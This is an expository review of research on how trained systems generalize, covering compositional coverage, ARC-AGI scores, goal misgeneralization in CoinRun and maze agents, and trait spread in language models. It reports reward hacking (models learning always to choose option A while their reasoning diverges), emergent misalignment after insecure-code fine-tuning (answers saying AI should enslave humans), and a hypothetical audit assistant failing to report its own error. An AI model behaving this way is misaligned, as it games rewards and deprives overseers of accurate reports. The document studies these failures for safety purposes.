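1. Two fragments, in the same positions, are functionally $k$-equivalent if $D$ contains at least $k$ different pairs of inputs that are identical except that one has the first fragment and the other has the second, and if both inputs in every such pair have the same correct output.
2. Link any two possible inputs that differ only by a swap of $k$-equivalent fragments.
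3. The $k$-coverage of $D$ is every input that a chain of such links connects to an input in $D$.

According to the principle, a learner that generalizes only by making such swaps can be reliable only inside the coverage. This is an upper limit, and a real network may be unreliable even inside the coverage. The number $k$ is how much evidence the learner needs. One shared question is weak evidence, because two different directors may have been born in the same city.

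To test this, Chang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style networks on invented two-step tasks. Each step was a random lookup table, so the networks could rely only on which fragments were interchangeable. With 50 symbols and 5,000 training examples, the coverage for $k$ = 1 included every new combination of familiar steps, but in practice this was not enough for the networks to master them all. A network trained on 10,000 examples improved sooner and reached higher accuracy on inputs supported by more shared contexts. Outside the coverage, its accuracy stayed at chance no matter how long it trained. Networks trained on about 20,000 examples mastered all the new combinations.

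Chang and colleagues also proved how much data such a learner needs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of examples $N$ grows with the number of symbols $n$ as

$$N \sim n^{\,2.5 - 0.5/k}$$

The exponent they measured was 2.26, close to the 2.25 that the formula gives for $k$ = 2. If the number of symbols doubles, the network needs about 4.8 times as many examples. Making the network about twenty times larger, from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, hardly changed the exponent, so on tasks like these a larger network does not make up for missing combinations.

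A harder case is a question like "How old was the director of *Inception* when it came out?" The film is needed twice, to identify the director and to find the release date, so two films by the same director are no longer interchangeable. Networks did not master tasks with this structure in normal training, even when trained on about 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations. One reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data, but it had not formed a single internal representation of the intermediate result.

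Random lookup tables lack regularities that a learner could use in real tasks. In arithmetic, for instance, the order of two added numbers doesn't matter, and the same operation can occur at several steps. Chang and colleagues expect learners to use such regularities to generalize beyond the coverage, so the principle limits one way of generalizing, not language models in general.

### New sequences that do an old job

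Some new combinations are equivalent to ones a network has already learned. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) studied sequences of six simple operations on strings of letters, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels, or finding the most frequent letter. If the most frequent letter is a vowel, removing the consonants before or after finding it gives the same result, so a network that has learned one of these sequences has in effect learned the other.

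Small networks trained to give only the final answer succeeded almost only when a test sequence of operations had much the same effect as a training sequence. Accuracy was 70% when every test sequence had such a match and 4% when none did. With random lookup tables, where no two sequences have the same effect, accuracy was zero even for sequences of two operations.

The conclusion depends on how strict the check for overlap is. The 4% figure comes from counting two sequences as equivalent if they agree on at least 1% of inputs. A 95% threshold would have missed many partial equivalences, and accuracy on the split with supposedly no overlap would have been 84%. Someone who removed only near-exact duplicates from a test could therefore think that a network generalizes well when it hardly generalizes at all.

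Networks trained to write out the result of each operation did much better and were nearly perfect on new sequences of the length they had trained on. Their accuracy still fell as operations moved to positions where those operations had seldom occurred in training. Writing out steps also helped in Chang and colleagues' experiments, where doubling the number of symbols in a three-step task multiplied the data needed by about 3.4 instead of 6.

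Pruthi and colleagues looked for the same effect in Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024, by fine-tuning it to predict the output of short programs. The model improved substantially on new programs when the fine-tuning data included other programs that did the same job, and only slightly when it didn't. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this. Real programs differ in many ways, so the researchers don't claim that the equivalent programs were the only cause of the improvement.

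It therefore matters which combinations of parts a system has already seen. In experiments with reinforcement learning, *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) found that a model needed to know the separate operations and also to have met them in combination. Training on short combinations helped more than training on long ones when the model faced new sequences of three or four steps. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that the benefits of training on combined tasks persisted when the structure of the problems changed, but the gains were modest when the problems required a skill the model had not practised.

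### Familiar steps in an unfamiliar task

Developers can also reduce the novelty a model faces. Most current systems run a language model inside a harness, software that controls what the model sees at each step and which tools it can use. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies a harness that keeps a long document outside the model. The model writes code to split up the document and send the pieces to fresh copies of itself. The whole task may be unlike anything in training, but each copy gets a short, familiar task, which Zhang and colleagues call "locally in-distribution".

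They trained an open model with 30 billion parameters on short tasks and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. They also trained it on one subject and tested it on another with the same structure. For example, it learned to find texts written in a similar style and then had to find similar mathematics problems. Its training scores rose with or without the harness. With the harness, its scores on the new tasks rose too, but without it, much less of the improvement carried over.

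Zhang and colleagues then compared what the main model wrote on new tasks with what it had written in training. The two were often very similar in harnesses that stored the document outside the model. In one of these harnesses, performance on some tasks still fell sharply because the model had learned habits such as reading a fixed part of the data, which works for a short document but not for a long one. Even similarity in the system's own behaviour can therefore mislead a forecaster if that behaviour suits only the training cases.

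### Which rule did the model find?

A correct answer to a puzzle doesn't show which rule produced it. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) criticizes tests of composition for looking only at the model's output and proposes examining the rules the model generates instead.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. When *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced the puzzles, people did far better than every machine tested. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 model got 77.1% right when it received the grids as numbers,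 compared with 73.0% for people, who saw pictures.

Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule in words and classified the answers by hand. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This fits all the examples, but the numbers were arbitrary, so the rule could give a different answer if the colours were numbered differently. The best models often used such unintended rules and stated the intended one considerably less often than people did. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers had people's rules only for puzzles those people had solved.

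With pictures, o3's accuracy fell to 5.6%, or 29.2% when it could run code, but a substantial share of the models' rules still captured the intended idea. In those cases the models had the concept but could not apply it to an image. A forecaster who looked only at accuracy would be too optimistic in the first setting and too pessimistic with pictures.

The rule a model states may not be the one it used, but in more than 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, the answer followed from the stated rule. The models in the study are more than a year old, and newer ones may choose the intended rule more often.

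### ARC-AGI in 2026

ConceptARC is a simpler relative of ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks that François Chollet began in 2019 to test whether a system can work out a rule it has not seen. The rules rely on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so the parts are meant to be familiar and the combination new. On the first version, the best entry in the 2024 competition scored about 54%, and a preview of o3 soon reached 88%. High scores took longer to reach on the second version, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in that version's competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

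The third version, from March 2026, consists of small interactive games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out the rules and the goal by trying things. The table shows how two models did in different setups.

| Model | Setup | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Model baseline | 30% |
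| Claude Opus 5 | NVIDIA's agent system | 100% |

The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it selects, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The higher score that EconoTimes (2026) reports for the same model came from what ARC Prize calls a provider adapter. NVIDIA (2026) published the results for Claude Opus 5. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with an adapter.

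Memory seems to explain much of the difference between setups. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes two settings that let GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and compress a long history instead of losing it. With both on, GPT-5.6 solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness.

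### Does low compound overlap still predict failure?

For small networks trained from scratch, it does, as long as the variety of the training data stays the same and the network has to answer without writing out steps. There is less evidence on larger models, but Pruthi and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuned models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) cites recent work reporting that robot-control models can also struggle to combine skills they learned separately.

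Nobody outside the developers can compute compound divergence for a frontier model, because doing so requires the training data. No published study appears to report how the frontier models of 2026 perform on the hardest CFQ splits. A high score would be hard to interpret, since CFQ has been public for years and its questions may well be in the pretraining data.

The ARC-AGI-3 results avoid part of this problem. GPT-6 Astra had the same training in both setups, so any measure of overlap between its training data and the games would give the same forecast for both, but its scores differed by 37 points. A better memory raised its score to 99.9%, so low overlap can't have made the games impossible for it. At least for these games, the model's setup matters more than how much the games resemble its training data as a whole.

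Overlap may still matter at the level of individual steps. The games are new, but moving an object, noticing what changed and trying something else are familiar steps, and a model with enough memory can chain them together. This explanation fits the findings on harnesses and written-out steps, but it remains a guess because nobody has measured the overlap of individual steps for a frontier model.

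The audit assistant's own error is also a new combination of familiar parts, but a much simpler one than an ARC-AGI-3 game. If a frontier model did not report the error, low compound overlap alone could not explain why. Models in 2025 had a blind spot for their own errors, which shows that a small change of role can cause failures even when a model has the skill it needs.

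## Which goal an agent learns when several fit the reward

In some ConceptARC puzzles, more than one rule fitted every example. Reinforcement learning has the same problem when more than one goal earns the full reward in training. The agent's behavior in a new situation then depends on which goal it learned, so a forecaster would like to know the goal in advance.

### A coin that moved

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right end, beside a wall. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, still avoiding the enemies.

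An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The difference may just be because the trained agent was better at staying alive.

"Get the coin", "go to the wall" and "move right" all earned the same reward in training. To find out whether the wall mattered, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through it. The agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, so "move right" describes its goal better than "go to the wall". But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

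The test levels differed from the training levels only in the coin's position, so a forecaster who judged by the levels' overall similarity would have expected the agent to do well.

In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made the failure much less common, and larger shares reduced it further. That result may be too encouraging. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that the CoinRun study tried no shares between 0 and 2%. They trained agents in three simple mazes and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and its substitute required different behaviour. To avoid the failure, ordinary training needed a share of about 10% in two of the mazes and about 1% in the third. An agent with the wrong goal loses reward only in these levels, so if they make up 1% of training,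 it can lose at most 1% of the possible reward. Training may well end before it corrects such a small loss.

### Shields without monsters

In one example from Shah and colleagues, the agent's own success changes its situation. The agent earns reward for eating apples and loses reward when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. The researchers trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. Late in these longer episodes, the agent had often destroyed all the monsters, but it kept collecting shields and missed out on apples.

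The training data was enough to tell the goals apart, since the agent had sometimes received reward for eating apples but never for collecting a shield. But "collect shields" worked well enough in 25-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes saw what happens after the monsters are gone, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of goal misgeneralization does not predict which goal an agent will learn. It implies only that more than one goal is possible and that the outcome depends on the learner's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others. Predicting the goal therefore requires measuring those biases.

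### 298 agents and 276 choices

Brown and Young did this for agents in small mazes. Each agent sees the maze as a picture and earns a reward for reaching an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The goals had three possible colours (black, red and blue) and four possible shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Some agents trained on one goal and others on two in sequence, with 3 million steps for each. The first 108 agents had only the goal object in their mazes. The other 190 came from training sequences that also used distractors, objects that carry no reward.

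The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They added a fourth colour and two more shapes for these tests, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair.

Nothing in training determines how an agent should choose between, say, a blue ring and a black plus. It might have chosen haphazardly. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the choice depends only on the difference between two scores:

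$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}$$

Under this assumption, an agent that usually picks A over B and B over C must pick A over C even more reliably. When fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often for 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences. But the scores came from watching the same agent choose, so this result doesn't yet show that an agent's preferences can be predicted from its training.

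### What the agents had learned to prefer

On average, the shape of the training goal influenced later choices more than its colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Colour mattered more in some cases. An agent trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red things, although one trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses. Brown and Young call features with a strong effect "salient".

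Early goals also persisted. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred diamonds and blue objects, although neither feature brought any reward in the second stage.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on another red shape and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross did. The order of the goals could therefore greatly change the final preferences, though it mattered little when the goals had nothing in common.

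Animals show a similar effect, which psychologists call blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a tone is then added to the light, the rat learns little about the tone because the light already predicts the food. The Rescorla-Wagner model, the standard account of blocking, helped inspire Brown and Young's forecasting method.

### Latent policy gradients

The method, which they call latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's network of 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers and simulates how training changes them. Write an object as a list $\phi$ with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each feature it lacks. Its value to the agent is

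$$V(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w$$

where $w$ holds the ten hidden numbers and $S$, the saliency matrix, controls how quickly the agent comes to value each feature. Values are additive, so a red cross is worth the value of red plus the value of a cross. In a maze with objects $a$ and $b$, the agent reaches $a$ first with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{V(a)}}{e^{V(a)} + e^{V(b)} + 1}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither object, which has a value of zero.

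Training on a goal $g$ changes $w$ in small steps that make reaching $g$ more probable. Without a distractor, each step is proportional to

$$(1 - \tau V(g)) \times P(g)\,(1 - P(g)) \times S^{T} g$$

The last factor gives the direction of the step, which depends only on the goal and on $S$. The first factor falls to zero when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$, so learning stops there. The constant $\tau$ allows for the fact that real agents don't pursue their goals perfectly, and a larger $\tau$ means a lower ceiling. If training lasts long enough to reach the ceiling, the result is

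$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1/\tau - V_{\text{old}}(g)}{g \cdot SS^{T} g}\; S^{T} g$$

Many settings of $w$ would give the goal a value of $1/\tau$, and training moves $w$ to the nearest one, which in geometric terms is a projection. A second stage of training starts where the first ended and moves $w$ to the nearest setting that satisfies the new goal. Old preferences survive because this changes $w$ no more than necessary.

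It follows that when the goal gains value, any other object $x$ gains a fixed fraction of that amount:

$$\text{fraction} = \frac{x \cdot SS^{T} g}{g \cdot SS^{T} g}$$

The matrix $SS^{T}$ therefore measures how similar objects are, and the more similar $x$ is to the goal, the more of the goal's value it receives.

### A red cross, then a red diamond

As an illustration, suppose every shape has a saliency of 1 and every colour a saliency of 0.5, all values start at zero, and we measure value in units of $1/\tau$. The matrix $SS^{T}$ squares the saliencies, so a shared shape counts for 1 and a shared colour for 0.25.

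An agent trains on a red cross until it values that object at 1. The cross shape contributes four times as much of this value as red does, so the agent values a black cross at 0.8 and a red diamond at 0.2. It then undergoes training on the red diamond, which needs to add only 0.8 to reach 1. Red receives a fifth of that and the diamond shape the rest, which leaves red worth 0.36, the cross shape 0.8 and the diamond shape 0.64.

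| Object | After training on a red cross | After further training on a red diamond | After training on a red diamond only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 1.16 | 0.2 |
| Black cross | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Black diamond | 0 | 0.64 | 0.8 |

This small calculation reproduces the main findings. Crosses keep their full value through the second stage. The earlier training lowers the final value of diamonds from 0.8 to 0.64 and raises that of red from 0.2 to 0.36.

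The red cross is now worth 1.16, more than the goal the agent has just trained on. With $\tau$ = 0.698, the value Brown and Young found for their agents, an agent in a maze with both objects would reach the red cross first about 50% of the time, the red diamond 40% of the time, and neither 10% of the time. A developer would not have seen this in the second stage of training, because its mazes contained no red crosses. After watching the agent reliably reach red diamonds, the developer might reasonably think it had switched to the new goal.

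### The learner's own measure of similarity

Brown and Young estimated the real saliencies by searching for the matrix $S$, the constant $\tau$ and the starting value that best reproduced the choices of all 298 agents. These 57 numbers are the same for every agent. In the resulting $SS^{T}$, a cross has strength 8.9, a ring or plus 6.1, blue 4.8, red 4.5, a diamond 3.5 and black 1.6. With this matrix in place of the invented saliencies, training on a red cross from zero gives a black cross about 0.69 and a red diamond about 0.29.

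The matrix also has entries for pairs of different features, because training on one feature sometimes changed how much an agent valued another. The agents' networks seem to have been more sensitive to whether a shape was filled in than to its outline. The similarity between the solid diamond and the hollow diamond is almost exactly zero, though a person might expect them to be alike. The hollow diamond is closer to the ring (0.73), and the solid circle is closer to the solid diamond (1.28) than to the ring (0.25). Neither the circle nor the hollow diamond was ever a training goal, so these entries depend entirely on what the agents did in the tests.

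In the similarity-coverage model, similarity comes from asking people, and in some work on language models it comes from activations. Here it comes from the choices of other agents with the same kind of network. This is closer to what a forecaster needs, but those agents have to be trained and tested first. The important test is whether the measure also predicts the choices of agents that were not used to find it.

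### Forecasts for new kinds of training

Brown and Young ran that test in three ways. First, they held out a quarter of the training sequences at a time. Second, they fitted the model to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict agents with two. Third, they fitted it to agents trained without distractors and used it to predict agents trained with them. The table gives the average error, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones, with zero being a perfect match.

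| Forecasting model | All data | Held-out sequences | From one stage to two | From no distractors to distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Adds pairs of features, no confusion between features | 0.161 | 0.164 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| No confusion between features | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
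| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probabilities for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The full model performed best in every comparison, and it was almost as accurate on held-out sequences as on the data used to fit it. It also worked on kinds of training that were not in that data, although its error rose by about a fifth when it was fitted to single-stage agents and tested on two-stage ones. Across all agents and objects, its predicted values had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the scores computed from the agents' choices, but this slightly overstates its accuracy because it was calculated on the data used for fitting.

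A forecaster who knew only the last stage of training would do much worse. This may be the most practically important comparison in the table, because developers train language models in several stages and outsiders often know little about the early ones.

Surprisingly, ignoring the order of the stages made the predictions only slightly worse. The worked example suggests why. If the agent had trained on the red cross and the red diamond together until both were worth 1, red would be worth 0.33 and each shape 0.67. Training on the cross first gives 0.36 for red, 0.80 for crosses and 0.64 for diamonds, which is not very different. When the goals share no feature, order makes no difference in this simple version. A model that ignores order can therefore score well on average and still be wrong about whether the agent prefers its old goal to its new one, which is the comparison that matters most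 to a developer. Brown and Young suspect that their model doesn't fully capture the effects of order either.

Fitting separate feature values to each agent's observed choices, rather than predicting them from training, gives an error of 0.125. This is a benchmark for how accurate a forecast with additive values could be. The full model, which uses only information about how each agent was trained, achieves about 89% of the improvement over equal probabilities that additive values allow. Fitting a separate value for every object lowers the error to 0.092. Additive values fit less well, even in this simple setting, because some agents valued particular combinations of colour and shape more or less than the sum of their parts.

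### Colour, shape and luck

These agents all used the same kind of network, learning algorithm and maze, so their preference for shape over colour may not hold in other setups. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite preference in an earlier experiment. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time.

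Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the reason by training over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of that maze. In the original, shrinking the picture for the agent made the line disappear about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. With that corrected, most agents still chose the yellow gem over a red line. When the line was green, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem, although their training differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and its training mazes.

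How a computer stores colours explains much, but not all, of the variation in the agents' preferences. Yellow is stored as a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking only at the green part of the image. That agent can't tell a green line from the yellow one it trained on, while an agent that relies on the red part doesn't detect its old goal in a green line. Both do equally well in training. In another batch of 512 agents, trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

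Red, blue and green each use a single colour channel in Brown and Young's mazes, which removes this ambiguity. But Brown and Young trained only one agent on each sequence, so they could not directly measure how much the seed matters. Their success at predicting preferences for held-out sequences suggests that the seed didn't determine most of them, since preferences set by the seed couldn't be predicted from the training sequence. Some of the remaining error may be due to chance, which no measure of overlap between training and deployment would remove. A developer who wants to forecast the behaviour of a single expensive model can't average over seeds either.

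### Always choosing A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a version of CoinRun for language models. They used reinforcement learning to train open models on multiple-choice mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. In one version of the training data, the correct answer was always option A, so solving the problem and choosing A earned the same reward.

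The results varied greatly between models. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 99% of the time on a test with shuffled answers, and its accuracy was about 26%, close to chance. When trained on shuffled answers, the same model got 67%. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters fell to 31%. One would expect this variation if each model had its own saliencies, but nobody has measured these for language models as Brown and Young did for their agents.

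Some models that chose A had still worked out the right answer. A language model judge found that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reasoned correctly but then chose a wrong option on about 66% of the problems. A stricter check, which only looked for the correct number in the reasoning, put the figure at 19%. By both measures, the model could still solve problems, but its final choice no longer depended on the answer it had worked out.

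The habit also outlasted the training that produced it. Mishra and colleagues trained the affected models for another 200 steps with shuffled answers. Several recovered on the mathematics problems, but two of the 1.5-billion-parameter runs still chose A for about 84% of questions on other subjects. That test had only 50 questions, and all of these models are small by 2026 standards. Still, the result resembles the persistence in the mazes, so good results on the retraining task are weak evidence that an earlier goal is gone.

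### When the goal is a relation

Colour and shape are surface features because each belongs to a single object, but many goals that people care about depend on how things are related. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching the object that matches the colour of a lamp in the maze. A red object then has to be worth more than a blue one when the lamp is red, and less when the lamp is blue. Additive values can't produce this reversal, because the lamp contributes equally to both objects and so can't change which one is worth more.

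One repair is to add features for combinations, such as "red object with a red lamp". Brown and Young tried something similar by adding pairs of an object's own features. This version left out confusion between features and did worse than their full model, but it did better than the other version that left out confusion, so the pairs carried some information. They also mention some theories from the psychology of conditioning that attach value to whole configurations instead of to their elements, but they have not yet tested this approach.

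Combinations would let the model fit the lamp task, but they wouldn't be enough to predict how an agent generalizes. Suppose an agent trained with red and blue lamps now meets a green one. If it learned "same colour", it will go straight to the green object, but if it learned two separate combinations, it has no reason to prefer that object. Both agents would have behaved identically in training. To predict which one a developer has, a forecaster would need to know whether the network represents sameness and how salient sameness is compared with the separate combinations. The forecaster could add "same colour" to the model's features but, as with "pets" in the Bayesian model, would have to think of it first.

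The earlier experiments offer a few hints about what agents do with such goals. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. Only opening a chest earns a reward, so a key is worth having only if there is a chest left for it. After training with twice as many chests as keys, the agent met levels with twice as many keys as chests, and it routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests. Similarly, a shield in the monster game is useful only while there are monsters. In both games, the agent acted somewhat as if an object had a fixed value, although its value depended on what else was in the level.

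But agents don't always reduce a relation to a fixed value. Shah and colleagues' agent, which followed its partner to the wrong spheres, had learned a relational goal, but the wrong one. It went wherever its partner went, whatever the colour of the sphere. Researchers designed most of these examples to produce a failure, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents learn each kind of goal.

For the audit assistant, the features that matter are already relations: who made the error, and whether the supervisor wants the report. If both are highly salient to the assistant, its training on welcome reports of other people's errors will generalize poorly to an unwelcome report of its own error. If it barely distinguishes its own errors from other people's, it should matter little who made the error.

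## How a trained trait spreads to others in language models

In the mazes, training an agent to reach a red cross also made it value other crosses and other red objects. Brown and Young could estimate the size of this effect because every object was just a colour and a shape. Training a language model on one trait also changes its other traits, but nobody has a list of the features that traits share. Researchers found the most widely discussed example of this spread by accident.

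### Insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for help and the response was code with a security vulnerability, without any comment or warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests. It also changed in conversations unrelated to code. On eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people. Some said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. After the same fine-tuning, the rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

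The result surprised researchers in the field. A forecaster who judged overlap by topic would have expected insecure code in programming tasks and normal behaviour elsewhere. Loss of safety training alone does not seem to explain the result, because the model usually still refused explicit requests for harmful help, and models fine-tuned to accept such requests did not become broadly misaligned.

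In another comparison, the responses contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example for educational purposes. Models trained on this version did not become misaligned in the same way. Since the code was identical, the difference came from whether the user wanted the vulnerability. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the training examples seem to show.

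Surface features, such as the format of the answer, also mattered. When asked to answer in the form of Python code, every model trained on insecure code gave a larger share of misaligned answers, including some that had seemed unaffected. A developer who tested those models only in ordinary conversation would have missed the problem.

### Distance from the training data

If format matters this much, plain similarity might predict where the misalignment appears. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this in four steps:

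1. Before any fine-tuning, they ran the original model on the training prompts, recorded its activations at the end of each prompt, and averaged them to find the centre of the training data.
2. They did the same for 822 test prompts from real conversations, chosen because a model could answer them in a harmful way.
3. They computed each test prompt's distance from the centre as 1 minus the cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.
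4. After fine-tuning, another model rated how harmful each answer was, from 0 to 100.

Answers were more harmful when prompts were closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73. It was only −0.07 for the original models, so the prompts near the training data weren't simply more provocative.

This is impressive for a forecast made before training, although some of the study's choices raise the figure. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts into groups of up to 20 and correlated the group averages, which removes much of the noise in single answers. They also reported the layer of the network that worked best, though many other layers worked too. Three of their four datasets contain requests for advice. Open-ended prompts lay closer to these, so distance may partly measure how much freedom a prompt gives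 the model. For insecure code, they found no strong link between distance and how open-ended a prompt was, so that explanation doesn't work there.

Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question, which kept its meaning the same, could greatly change how harmful the answers were. Distance hardly predicted these changes or those from paraphrasing (correlations between −0.23 and 0.07). Li and colleagues did better by fitting a direction in the activations to the harm ratings (correlations between 0.33 and 0.75). However, those ratings come from the fine-tuned model, so a developer could not use this method before training.

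The measure also differs from similarity in the similarity-coverage model because it uses the average of the training data rather than the nearest case. If a dataset mixed medical advice with code, its average might not be close to either kind of data.

### Spread between 66 values

Emergent misalignment concerns one broad bad outcome. Two studies from October 2026 instead trained many traits separately and measured how each affected all the others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues took 66 values from the constitution Anthropic publishes to describe how its Claude models should behave. Two of these values, pointing out problems the user didn't ask about and acknowledging one's own mistakes, would interest the audit firm.

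The researchers trained 49 of the values, one at a time, into four open base models with about 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used two methods, supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 examples per value and direct preference optimization on 4,000 pairs of responses per value. The second method makes the better response in each pair more probable relative to the other.

To test the models, they wrote 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. On average, each value appears in about 340 of them. If $a$ is how far a model follows value $v_2$ before training on $v_1$, and $a'$ is how far it does so afterwards, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the generalization score is

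$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

The score is the change divided by the largest possible change in that direction, with falls counted as negative. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 scores 0.5, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 scores −0.5. A rise from 0.9 to 0.95 also scores 0.5, so even a small rise can produce a large score when a model already follows a value almost all the time.

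The scenarios force a choice between values, so a model that follows one value more often will usually follow another less often. The scores therefore measure changes in the model's priorities. A model could become more honest and more considerate in everyday use without both scores rising.

### Persona vectors and the other predictors

For each pair of values, Liu and colleagues computed how similar the two were and checked whether similarity predicted the generalization score. They represented the values in five ways:

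- The written description, turned into a list of numbers by a program that gives similar lists to sentences with similar meanings.
- Example behaviour. The same program processed responses that support the value and responses that oppose it, and the researchers took the difference.
- Weight differences. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on the supporting responses and another on the opposing ones, then subtracted one set of parameters from the other.
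- Persona vectors, which use the model's activations.
- Gradient directions, which estimate how preference training on the value would push those activations.

A persona vector is the difference between a model's activations when a response shows a trait and when it shows the opposite. To compute one for honest feedback on creative writing, for instance, the researchers would proceed as follows:

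1. The model writes a set of prompts, each with an honest response and a falsely flattering one.
2. The researchers run both kinds of response through the model and record the activations at each layer.
3. At each layer, they average the activations for the honest responses and subtract the average for the flattering ones. This gives one candidate vector per layer.
4. They add each candidate to the model's activations while it answers other questions, and keep the one that shifts the answers most towards honesty.

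Subtracting one average from the other removes much of what the two kinds of response share, such as the topic. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for honest responses and (1, 1) for flattering ones. The vector would be (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0). If the vector for another value were (1, 1), the cosine similarity between the two vectors would be 0.71, and we would expect training on one value to strengthen the other.

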